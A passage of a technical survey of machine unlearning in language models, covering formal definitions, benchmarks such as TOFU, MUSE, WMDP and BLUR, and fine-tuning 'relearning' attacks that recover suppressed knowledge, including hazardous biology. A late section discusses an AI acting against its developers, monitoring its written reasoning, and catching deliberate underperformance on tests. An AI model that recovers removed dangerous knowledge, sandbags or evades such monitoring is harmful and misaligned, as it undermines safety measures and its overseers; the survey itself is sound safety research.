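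The definition applies to methods, and a single model that favours May could have come from either process, since one retrained model in twelve would favour it too. A regulator checking whether a company had met this standard would therefore need to examine how the company made the model, as well as the model itself.

### Untraining and unlearning

Suppose three documents in the training data give Ana's birthday and the developer finds only one of them. A model retrained without that document would still learn her birthday from the other two. Under the definition, a method that hardly changes the model therefore succeeds, even though the developer wanted the model to forget the birthday.

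Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two problems. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set F, which is what the (ε, δ) definition describes. They reserve "unlearning" for removing everything that the examples stand for, such as a fact, a concept or a kind of behaviour. F may contain only a few of the examples in D that show the concept. If F* is the set of all such examples, unlearning in their sense requires a model indistinguishable from T(D∖F*), though the method receives only F. The two problems are the same if F contains all of F*.

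How far apart they are otherwise depends on how much the model has memorised. The memorisation score of an example, as Vitaly Feldman defined it in 2020, is

Pr[correct on the example, if trained on D] − Pr[correct on the example, if trained on D without it].

Suppose only one document gives Ana's birthday. If the original model gets it right with probability 0.98, and a model trained without the document does so with probability 0.08, the document's score is 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90. If three documents give the birthday, each may score close to zero, because the other two are enough to teach it. When an example scores near zero and has little effect on the model's other answers, a developer can untrain it by leaving the model as it is. But to unlearn the birthday, she would have to change the model a good deal. A model trained with differential privacy is an extreme case. It memorises almost nothing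 about any single example, so untraining one takes no work, but it may still have learned the general pattern well.

Triantafillou and colleagues show that confusing untraining with unlearning causes practical problems. In experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, methods that worked when the developer had found all the corrupted examples failed badly when she had found only some. By Triantafillou and colleagues' account, the methods were built for untraining, but the experiments required unlearning. The choice of test also depends on the goal. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. If the attack fails to detect the forget set, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model could still explain how to handle a pathogen, using what it learned from similar texts outside the forget set.

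Researchers already use the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that nobody has defined them. They add that it is unclear whether the terms describe what a method works on or what it achieves, since deleting a few examples can remove nothing, one fact or a whole concept. This seems right. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that their own definition of unlearning depends on F*, and in practice no one may be able to say which examples belong to it. They set aside general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these may come from so many examples that there is no natural set to leave out. Dangerous knowledge may be similar. If a model can reconstruct a route to a chemical weapon from ordinary chemistry, as Barez and colleagues fear, it is hard to say how much of the chemistry belongs in F*. The statistical standard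 is therefore clearest for untraining, where the forget set is a definite list.

### Unlearning from the forget set alone

The definition lets the method U use the whole training dataset. In practice, a developer may have lost the dataset or may want a method that doesn't need it. Plain gradient ascent, for example, uses only the original model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that such methods cannot always work.

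Their simplest example is a classifier that labels every number at or above a threshold as positive, and sets the threshold at the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Training on either gives a threshold of 3. If someone asks to have the example at 3 removed, retraining would give a threshold of 5 on the first dataset and 8 on the second. But the unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it cannot determine which threshold is right. The best it can do across both datasets is to output 5 half the time and 8 half the time. It would then be wrong half the time on either dataset, so δ would have to be at least 0.5 under the (ε, δ) definition.

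The example also shows a deep difference from AGM, where only the agent's beliefs, the request and her preferences matter. The two classifiers classify every number the same way and receive the same request, yet the statistical standard requires different outcomes for them. Success therefore depends on the model's history, which may have left no trace in the model.

Radić and colleagues use a related measure of distance between distributions, the Rényi divergence. A bound on it implies an (ε, δ) guarantee. They compare the unlearned model with what the method outputs when it receives the retrained model and an empty forget set. A method that always output the same model would pass this comparison, so they also require the method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget, a condition much like Vacuity. They show that the problem affects several standard kinds of learning.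 For one type of support vector machine, no method that works from the forget set alone and meets the Vacuity-like condition can stay within any fixed bound on all datasets, even if it only has to remove one example.

A model can avoid the problem by storing more about its training data, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much it would need. When the threshold classifier learns from n numbers out of N possible ones, its threshold carries log(N/n) bits of information about the data, over the datasets they consider. To handle any request to forget up to m examples, where m is at most half of n, it would need on the order of m · log(N/n) bits. With 1,000 examples out of 1,024,000 possible numbers, the ordinary classifier carries 10 bits, but it would need about 1,000 to support removing any 100 examples without error. In another of their constructions, which uses ridge regression (a standard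 way of fitting a line), the fitted model is the same for every dataset and so carries no information about the data. To support single deletions from 800 examples, it would need about 158 bits.

This result is uncomfortable for privacy, because a model that can forget on request without using stored data has to retain more information about everyone. Gradient ascent could still work on language models, since the proofs concern guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, and a method may do well on the requests it receives. Large networks also memorise much more than a threshold. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memorisation, and they have not worked out the bounds for modern architectures.

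### TOFU and MUSE: comparing with one retrained model

Public benchmarks replace the comparison between distributions with one that takes less compute. The most common is TOFU, the dataset of 200 invented authors, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on only the retain set, run an unlearning method on the first, and compare the result with the second.

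For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer, because a model may find the exact wording from its training unusually likely, and it also writes five false answers in the same style. If the reworded answer is that Carmen Montenegro's main genre is historical fiction, a false one might say romance. With every probability adjusted for the length of the answer,

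truth ratio = (average probability of the false answers) / (probability of the reworded correct answer).

A low ratio means the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones. Each model has one ratio per question, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios. For every possible value, it compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below that value, then takes the largest difference. It converts this difference into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared the model fine-tuned on everything with the one never trained on the forgotten authors, so the test can detect learning.

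None of the four methods tested did well. With two authors to forget, every p-value stayed below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant difference, even after ten passes through the forget set. With more authors to forget, some methods reached high p-values, but the models had become useless for anything else. But within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, on the two-author task.

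A p-value of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can miss large differences when there are few questions. By the usual approximation, a gap must reach about 0.30 to be significant with the 40 questions of the smallest task, against about 0.10 with the 400 questions of the largest. TOFU also compares one unlearned model with one retrained model on one measurement, so it covers only a tiny part of what R could be in the (ε, δ) definition. Still, TOFU sets the right target, since a model fails whether it still prefers the truth or avoids it too strongly.

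MUSE uses real text, with models fine-tuned on BBC news articles in one experiment and on the Harry Potter books in another. The starting models had not seen the text before. MUSE tests six things: whether the unlearned model still reproduces the text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the text, whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data, how well the model does on the retain set, how well unlearning works with larger forget sets, and how well it works with several requests in a row.

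The third test comes closest to the statistical standard. The attack measures how familiar a text looks to the model. Write AUC for the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar than a random text the model has never seen. For a retrained model this should be about 0.5, and in the news experiment it was 0.47. For the original model it was close to 0, because the forget set nearly always looked more familiar. The score is

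privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

A large negative score means the method has forgotten too little, and a large positive score means it has forgotten too much. The table gives some of the news results. All the scores except privacy leakage measure overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Answers about forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained articles |
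|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, also trained on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO, kept close to the original model on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on articles it never saw, since a sensible guess about a news story shares some words with the real one. Lee and colleagues treat scores below the retrained model's as a success in stopping memorisation, but by the statistical standard a score of zero also fails to match the retrained model. Gradient difference shows the same problem more clearly. Its leakage of 108% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, which means that forgotten articles were less predictable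 to the model than unseen ones in about 98% of comparisons. An attacker could pick them out about as easily as before by looking for unusually low predictability instead of high. Gradient ascent leaked least, but it also destroyed the model, which presumably made all news equally unpredictable to it.

The other two tests matter to a company that has to keep its model running. Scores on retained articles fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and also fell with each of four successive requests. A company may not be able to save up requests and handle them together, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, European law gives it 30 days to act on each one.

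### WMDP and RESTOR: other points of reference

WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. Its target is 25%, the score expected from guessing, but a model trained without the hazardous texts would probably score higher. Li and colleagues left truly sensitive information out of the benchmark and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. A model trained on ordinary biology and chemistry would presumably answer some of these questions correctly. Aiming for chance is closer to AGM's Success postulate than to the statistical standard, because the aim is to remove the knowledge, whichever texts it came from.

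They say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, tests whether unlearning bad data restores the knowledge it displaced. The researchers started with Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of their questions about 1,051 facts on 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and trained the model on them. Then they ran an unlearning method on the passages without giving it any of the correct facts. The uncorrupted model serves as the reference, so they didn't need to retrain one.

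In one version of the experiment, each passage mixed five false facts with four true ones about unrelated things. Corruption lowered the model's accuracy to 45.7%. NPO raised it to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of the questions the model had answered correctly before the corruption but not after. Gradient ascent did so for 21%, and for 66% it replaced the false answer with another wrong one. Gradient ascent made the model forget what the passages said, as a test on the forget set alone would have confirmed, but it did not undo their effect.

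Here the statistical standard and AGM conflict. The corrupted model has the false belief that Mandela was born in the United States and has lost the true belief that he was born in South Africa. If unlearning removes the false belief and restores the true one, the model gains a belief, which Inclusion forbids. But a model never trained on the false passages would have the true belief, so the statistical standard requires unlearning to restore it. Neither Rezaei and colleagues nor the logicians discuss this case. The statistical standard is more useful to a developer who wants to repair a poisoned model.

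How well NPO would do elsewhere is uncertain. Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and let the unlearning methods change only the added LoRA weights. The correct facts had therefore never been overwritten, and ordinary fine-tuning might do more lasting harm. Facts also returned more often in categories where the model had been more accurate to begin with, such as citizenship, than in categories such as cause of death. In one experiment, none of the three methods restored the facts. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that the training text contained many varied falsehoods about each. The model's accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and after unlearning it was between 28% and 32% for all three methods.

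### How far the scores can be trusted

Most benchmarks ask separate questions about the forget set and the retain set, and no question covers both. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that 82% of the 72 unlearning papers they reviewed from 2024 evaluated their methods this way. They then changed the questions slightly, as an ordinary user might without meaning any harm.

On TOFU they put two questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. The retrained model made up an answer to the first and got the second right, as one would hope. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused to answer either. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set. The classifier labelled the whole prompt harmless, so the model answered both questions correctly and revealed information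 about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent gave much the same answers about remembered authors whether or not the prompt also asked about a forgotten one, but its scores on those questions were already lower than those of the other two methods.

For WMDP, they changed only the questions that the model should still be able to answer, replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to forget. The right answer was still there, and the change would not mislead someone who knew the subject. Overall accuracy dropped by 27% for the model unlearned with RMU. The drop seems to be a side effect of RMU, which trains the network to malfunction whenever a text looks like the forbidden subject.

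The unlearned model lost much more accuracy than the original, which suggests that unlearning caused part of the drop. RMU doesn't explain all of it, since language models are sensitive to wording in general and the original model also lost 12%. The difference was even larger on college biology, where the original model lost 2% and the unlearned one lost 20%.

Thaker and colleagues also show how easily a method can exploit a benchmark. They wrote a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. The filter changes no weights and would be of little use against people who don't give full names. It handled every question correctly for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of the forget questions for the largest, failing on one that gave only a surname. ECO's success on WMDP depended on the word "college",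 which appeared only in the names of the harmless subjects. The evaluation software begins each question by naming its subject, and without that opening line the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than guessing.

These results are strong evidence against the benchmarks but much weaker evidence against the statistical standard. The filter succeeds if one counts refusals, but Thaker and colleagues note that a fixed refusal does not match what a retrained model would output. The paired questions also have a definite right answer because a retrained model is available for comparison. Thaker and colleagues recommend studying unlearning on fine-tuning data, as TOFU does, so that retraining is feasible. They are wary of fixing each flaw with a new benchmark, which they expect to lead to a repeating cycle of new flaws and new fixes.

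Several of the same researchers still built a new benchmark, BLUR (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which tests models where what to forget and what to keep overlap. It has 400 paired questions for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter, each joining a question about the forget set to an unrelated one. It also extends the trick with wrong options to a list of terms from the forget set, so a question in abstract algebra might offer "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, alongside numbers. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones.

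Some overlap is harder to handle than a paired question. Hu and colleagues ask what a model that has unlearned bioweapons should say about whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. If the developer had a definite forget set, the correct response would be whatever a model trained without it would say. WMDP offers no such model, so the developer has to decide how the model should respond.

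BLUR also includes texts for fine-tuning the unlearned model before testing it, ranging from passages about Harry Potter to lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The (ε, δ) definition covers this kind of test. R can be the set of models that give Ben's birthday after fine-tuning on Ana's, and a method that meets the definition would produce such models about as often as retraining does. A retrained model can therefore serve as the control in a relearning experiment.

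## Unlearning as resistance to relearning

By the third standard for unlearning, knowledge is gone only if a little training does not bring it back. Suppose two models fail to give Ben's birthday. After brief fine-tuning on other people's birthdays, one correctly answers "June" and the other still guesses. The new training data didn't include Ben's birthday, so unless the training improved its guessing, the first model already had the answer in its weights.

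Other ways of looking for leftover knowledge miss too much. Asking questions shows what a model tends to say, and unlearning changes that tendency whether or not it removes the knowledge. Testers can also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but they can't try them all. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones written by people. Linear probes can also miss knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning changes the model's tendency directly. If the model has the answer and only withholds it, training it to answer similar questions should make it give the answer.

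Deeb and Roger also define removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year was correct, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, treated as random, θ the original model's weights and U the unlearning method. Removal then means

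I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer. For Ben's birth month it can be anything from 0 to log₂ 12, which is about 3.6 bits.

A retrained model meets this condition if the rest of its training data contains no clue to Ben's birthday. A model that gives "June" far too low a probability fails, because the low probability also reveals the month. A network with random weights would pass, so this standard needs a separate requirement that the model stay useful.

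Nobody can compute the mutual information for a large network, but a successful attack sets a lower limit on it. Suppose an attacker gets four-option questions right with probability p, and the four options were equally likely beforehand. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives

I ≥ 2 − h(p) − (1 − p) · log₂ 3 bits per question,

where h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.25, which is guessing, the limit is zero. For p = 0.6 it is about 0.4 bits, and for p = 0.9 about 1.4 of the possible 2. A failed attack sets no upper limit, since a better one might have succeeded.

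### Early relearning tests

Researchers first measured how quickly a model relearned. They counted the training steps it needed to regain its accuracy on the forget set, or trained it on a few forgotten examples and measured how much it recovered. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, made relearning one of eight checks on a single model. Of the 17 earlier papers they list, only one had used fine-tuning as a test.

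Lynch and colleagues tested Who's Harry Potter, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 rated how much knowledge of the series the model revealed when continuing short passages, and the model scored 77% below the original. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model scored nearly as high as the original had before fine-tuning. Jailbreak prompts had raised the unlearned model's score only modestly.

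This result does not show how much the model had kept, because a model trained on 8,000 sentences of Harry Potter would learn something about the books even if it had kept nothing. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the BLUR researchers, notes that the excerpts directly answer some of the test prompts, such as one asking who Harry's friends are, and calls this learning rather than relearning.

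### The protocol

Later tests try to keep the two apart. In outline, they go like this:

1. Run the unlearning method on the whole forget set, for instance on both Ana's birthday and Ben's.
2. Choose a relearn set that neither contains the held-out targets nor implies them. Ana's birthday will do if the target is Ben's.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the relearn set within a fixed budget of training steps, trying several learning rates (the size of each step).
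4. Ask about the held-out targets, and compare the answers with those of a model that never learned them and has had the same fine-tuning.

If the relearn set contained Ben's birthday, the test would prove little, because a retrained model would learn it too. The tester could still measure how fast each model learns it. But as Deeb and Roger observe, the number of training steps can't be interpreted without a baseline, and some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

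A retrained model can supply the baseline. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes models on the TOFU forget set and finds that those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regain the answers rapidly, while the retrained model resists relearning better than any of the unlearned ones. This difference suggests that the unlearned models had retained some of the knowledge. In *BLADE* (2026), the new method also does worse after one pass through the forget set, but without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to fresh learning.

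The budget also affects the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats one attack with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes in the weights. No model regained anything with SGD, the simplest optimizer, and every model lost its general usefulness with Adafactor. An attack that fails on every model cannot show which methods are robust, so *Distance Is Not Enough* disregards any setting in which no model regains much. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) guards against weak attacks by fine-tuning on 10% or 30% of the forget set at three learning rates and reporting the highest score on the rest.

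### Facts that do not imply one another

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment so that the relearn set could not teach the targets. They split a list of forgotten facts at random into T, which the attacker has, and V, the held-out targets. The developer then looks for the unlearning method

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V of Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ))].

The developer unlearns both T and V, the attacker uses T to recover as many facts in V as possible, and the developer wants the method that lets the best attacker recover the fewest. E is the average over random splits. The tested attack is fine-tuning on T. It should succeed if unlearning has mostly trained the model to withhold facts of a certain kind, because training on T would undo the withholding for V as well.

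They used four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining, the model's original training run |
| MMLU | A broad academic test, grouped into ten subject areas with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed overlapping ones | Pretraining |
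| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

In each test, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The original model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The facts were unlearned as plain sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it. The attack ran for up to six passes through T at each of six learning rates. The best result was kept and averaged over two choices of V.

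For facts from pretraining, more than 88% of the original accuracy returned, whichever method they had used. Their abstract describes this as a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but the calculation is

(accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

Dividing by the original model's accuracy after retraining is fair, because practice with the question format may help that model too. But the ratio makes the attack look somewhat more successful than it was, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original scores 60%. A model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original's score. Most of the knowledge came back by either measure.

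Unlearning more aggressively did not prevent relearning. On the Years dataset, a stronger setting of RMU reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25%, so the model had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Training on T still brought back many of the forgotten dates.

On Random Birthdays, RMU again mostly hid the facts, but the ratio for the other two methods was below 35%. For comparison, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of these people and trained it on T. It got at most 31.2% of V right, which is a little above chance, perhaps because they reported the best of many runs. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a ratio under 35% is about what a model with no knowledge of V would get. By this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers seem to have removed most of what fine-tuning had added.

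The first version of the paper reported the opposite. A reviewer's question revealed that some names appeared twice in the dataset with different birthdays. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the information no longer returned.

They suspect that fine-tuning changes a network only superficially, so that its effects are easier to reverse, and they recommend testing methods on facts from pretraining. This counts against TOFU and MUSE, whose target facts all come from fine-tuning. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and facts from pretraining differ from fine-tuned ones in other ways too. The year in which Juan Carlos became king of Spain, unlike an invented person's birth year, appears in many documents and is connected to many other facts the model has learned.

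Deeb and Roger also tested the attack on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze that half and used gradient difference on the second half to suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the rest. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%. This makes the attack's failure to bring back the ordinary Random Birthdays more convincing, though the hiding was artificial and facts might be hidden in a network in ways that the attack would not undo.

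The design requires a list of facts where knowing some does not help anyone guess the others. There is no obvious way to make such a list for a skill such as programming, so the test cannot show whether a model has lost the skill.

### Loosely related text

Hu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows less. This attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, using either public weights or a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the full forget set.

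One experiment used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten TOFU authors. An attacker with part of the forget set then fine-tuned the model on text that named one book by each author, and asked it for the others. When asked what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had written besides *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model made up a title, "Tensor Law". After relearning, it gave the right one, *Le Petit Sultan*.

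The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief. After 30 steps of unlearning, it succeeded 40% of the time with 30 steps of relearning and 20% with 60, as the model began to repeat phrases from the relearn set. A Phi-1.5 model trained only on the relearn set never produced a missing title, so Hu and colleagues ruled out that the text itself gave the answers away.

For WMDP, the attacker had only public information. The researchers chose 15 questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the terms in them, and then had it filter out any answers. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on this text and asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. The table gives the scores for Zephyr-7B.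 The first three methods in the table changed the model only through LoRA.

| Method | Original model | Unlearned | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| RMU | 5.92 | 1.89 | 2.24 |

RMU seems to have resisted relearning, but only as measured by written answers. On multiple-choice questions, unlearning had lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and the same relearning raised it to 48.1%. When the model had to write an answer, it mostly repeated a single token. Before fine-tuning again, Hu and colleagues set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero. The score for written answers rose to 4.84, while multiple-choice accuracy was 40.3%, lower than before. A tester who looked only at written answers and didn't know which layer to reset would have concluded that RMU had worked.

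The WMDP results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the TOFU ones. Zephyr-7B learned this material in pretraining, so there was no control model trained without it. The filter may have missed some answers, and background on a subject can help a model work out an answer it never memorised. Hu and colleagues varied the relearn text for a model unlearned with gradient ascent. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 24.7% before relearning, 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish, 43.8% after general background in German and 47.8% after the same kind of background in English. Fine-tuning alone was therefore not enough to produce the larger gains, but this comparison doesn't show whether the background text reminded the model of what it had learned or taught it the material again.

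They had better controls for copyrighted text. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on a GPT-4 summary of facts about the three main characters. After this fine-tuning, the model completed passages from the novel much more accurately, sometimes word for word. Fine-tuning on the summary did not help a model that had never memorised the paragraphs. That model's overlap with the true text was 0.145 before the fine-tuning and 0.141 after.

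A small experiment suggests how training on related text can bring back forgotten text that it does not contain. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise strings of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They then made it forget a set of male names, until it never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on strings that stopped at "Anthony", "Mark" became more likely as well. If the pair had appeared seven times in each memorised string, it came back in 8% of tests after 7 steps of relearning, 48% after 12 and all after 17, but if it had appeared only once, it never came back.

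Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each token given the ones before it but leaves the associations between tokens in place. When fine-tuning makes "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" becomes likely again too.

This explanation fits a book title and its author better than it fits Deeb and Roger's results. The date of the Spanish king's accession has no special association with the release date of Pac-Man, yet training on some dates brought back others. A general habit of withholding dates would account for that. Both mechanisms may operate, but the independent facts are stronger evidence about whether the knowledge was removed, because a model could not learn V from T.

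### What later work found

All these models were small and date from 2024 or earlier. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes attacks on newer ones, up to Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B, the methods that looked best before the attack produced the models that regained the most afterwards. Testers need to measure more than the target subject, however. After gradient ascent had wrecked Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the forget set by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. The training had therefore partly repaired the model as a whole instead of bringing back a particular subject.

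In BLUR, training on text about the same subject as the forgotten material brought back more of that material than training on unrelated text did. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's relearn sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of same-subject text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum worked about as well as text about the books.

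They argue that the form of a sentence matters more than its subject, and measure similarity of form as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / (length of the longer sentence),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other. "Ana was born in May" and "Ben was born in June" are seven changes apart, and the longer has 20 characters, so their similarity is 0.65.

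Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether retraining let it give an author's full name from the place and date of birth. One relearn set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, although only the first contained them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set brought back none, while the second brought names back within a few updates.

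This result is consistent with Deeb and Roger's, since their relearning and test questions had the same format. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning made relearning less effective. But form cannot be the whole explanation. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods related to RMU, finds that unrelated text does not bring knowledge back, while text on hazardous biology also restores knowledge of cybersecurity.

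A method's resistance to relearning also depends on the relearn set. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods such as NPO generally do better against fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, while methods such as RMU do better against fine-tuning on other subjects. If a test uses only one attack, which kind of method ranks higher could therefore depend on the data used in that attack.

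Researchers now use Deeb and Roger's test as a benchmark. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses it with all four datasets, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a new method that lets much less knowledge be recovered than earlier ones did. Some researchers doubt the test itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning on questions about some invented people improved answers about others, which should have been impossible. A gain on held-out targets may therefore not come entirely from hidden knowledge.

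### Whether removal is worth demanding

Deeb and Roger's main reason for wanting to remove dangerous knowledge is that a developer who only suppresses it has to anticipate every way of getting it out. If the knowledge is gone, a new jailbreak can't extract it.

Roger has also argued that removing certain knowledge from an AI system would make it less dangerous if it tried to act against its developers. Some of that knowledge would be very hard to rediscover from scratch. The system might work out the rest given enough time, but with current methods it would have to reason at length in writing, and developers who monitor that reasoning could notice.

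He adds that removal is relatively easy to check. If a model is deliberately doing badly on tests, training it on correct answers to the same kind of question should make this hard to keep up. But he does not expect removal to work for every ability, and he thinks it will fail for more of them as systems become more capable. He also does not expect it to reduce the danger from a radically superintelligent system.

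One can object that this standard demands too much of a company that keeps its weights private, because a user who can only send prompts cannot run a relearning attack. Deeb and Roger concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires, and that making knowledge hard enough to reach might be enough. Hu and colleagues likewise accept that prompt filters could block their attack, because an attacker must still ask the relearned model the dangerous question.

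It is hard to judge when knowledge is difficult enough to reach. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that simple changes to the prompt, without fine-tuning, could bring back much of what two unlearning methods had suppressed. A company whose model fails a relearning test therefore has some reason to worry about prompts too, though the test cannot show that a user will find one that works. The objection no longer applies if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

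## What a relearning attack proves

If an unlearned model gives Ben's birthday again after fine-tuning, its weights may have held the birthday all along, which would mean the unlearning method failed. But the model may also have learned the birthday from the new data, in which case the test doesn't show whether the method worked. Researchers try to rule out fresh learning by choosing fine-tuning data that doesn't contain the answer, but they disagree about how well this works.

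### The relearning gap

A retrained model can settle the matter, where one exists. Whatever it gets right after fine-tuning on the relearn set, it must have guessed, inferred from its other knowledge or picked up from the relearn set. Write M_U for the unlearned model, M_R for the retrained model and S for the relearn set, and let F_S(M) be the model that results from fine-tuning M on S. Then

relearning gap = acc(F_S(M_U)) − acc(F_S(M_R)),

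where acc is accuracy on the held-out targets. This follows a criterion that Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, set for an ideal unlearning method: after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model should do no better on the forget set than the retrained one.

Suppose the forget set contains the birthdays of many people like Ben, and the relearn set contains only Ana's and a few others'. After fine-tuning on the relearn set, the unlearned model names the right month for 70% of the remaining people and the retrained model for 10%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If both models score 70%, the gap is zero, and both must have got the answers from the relearn set somehow.

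A small gap in accuracy between two models is weak evidence that they differ in knowledge. Deeb and Roger held out 157 four-option questions at a time. With that many questions, two models guessing independently at random will differ by about 10 percentage points or more in one test out of twenty.

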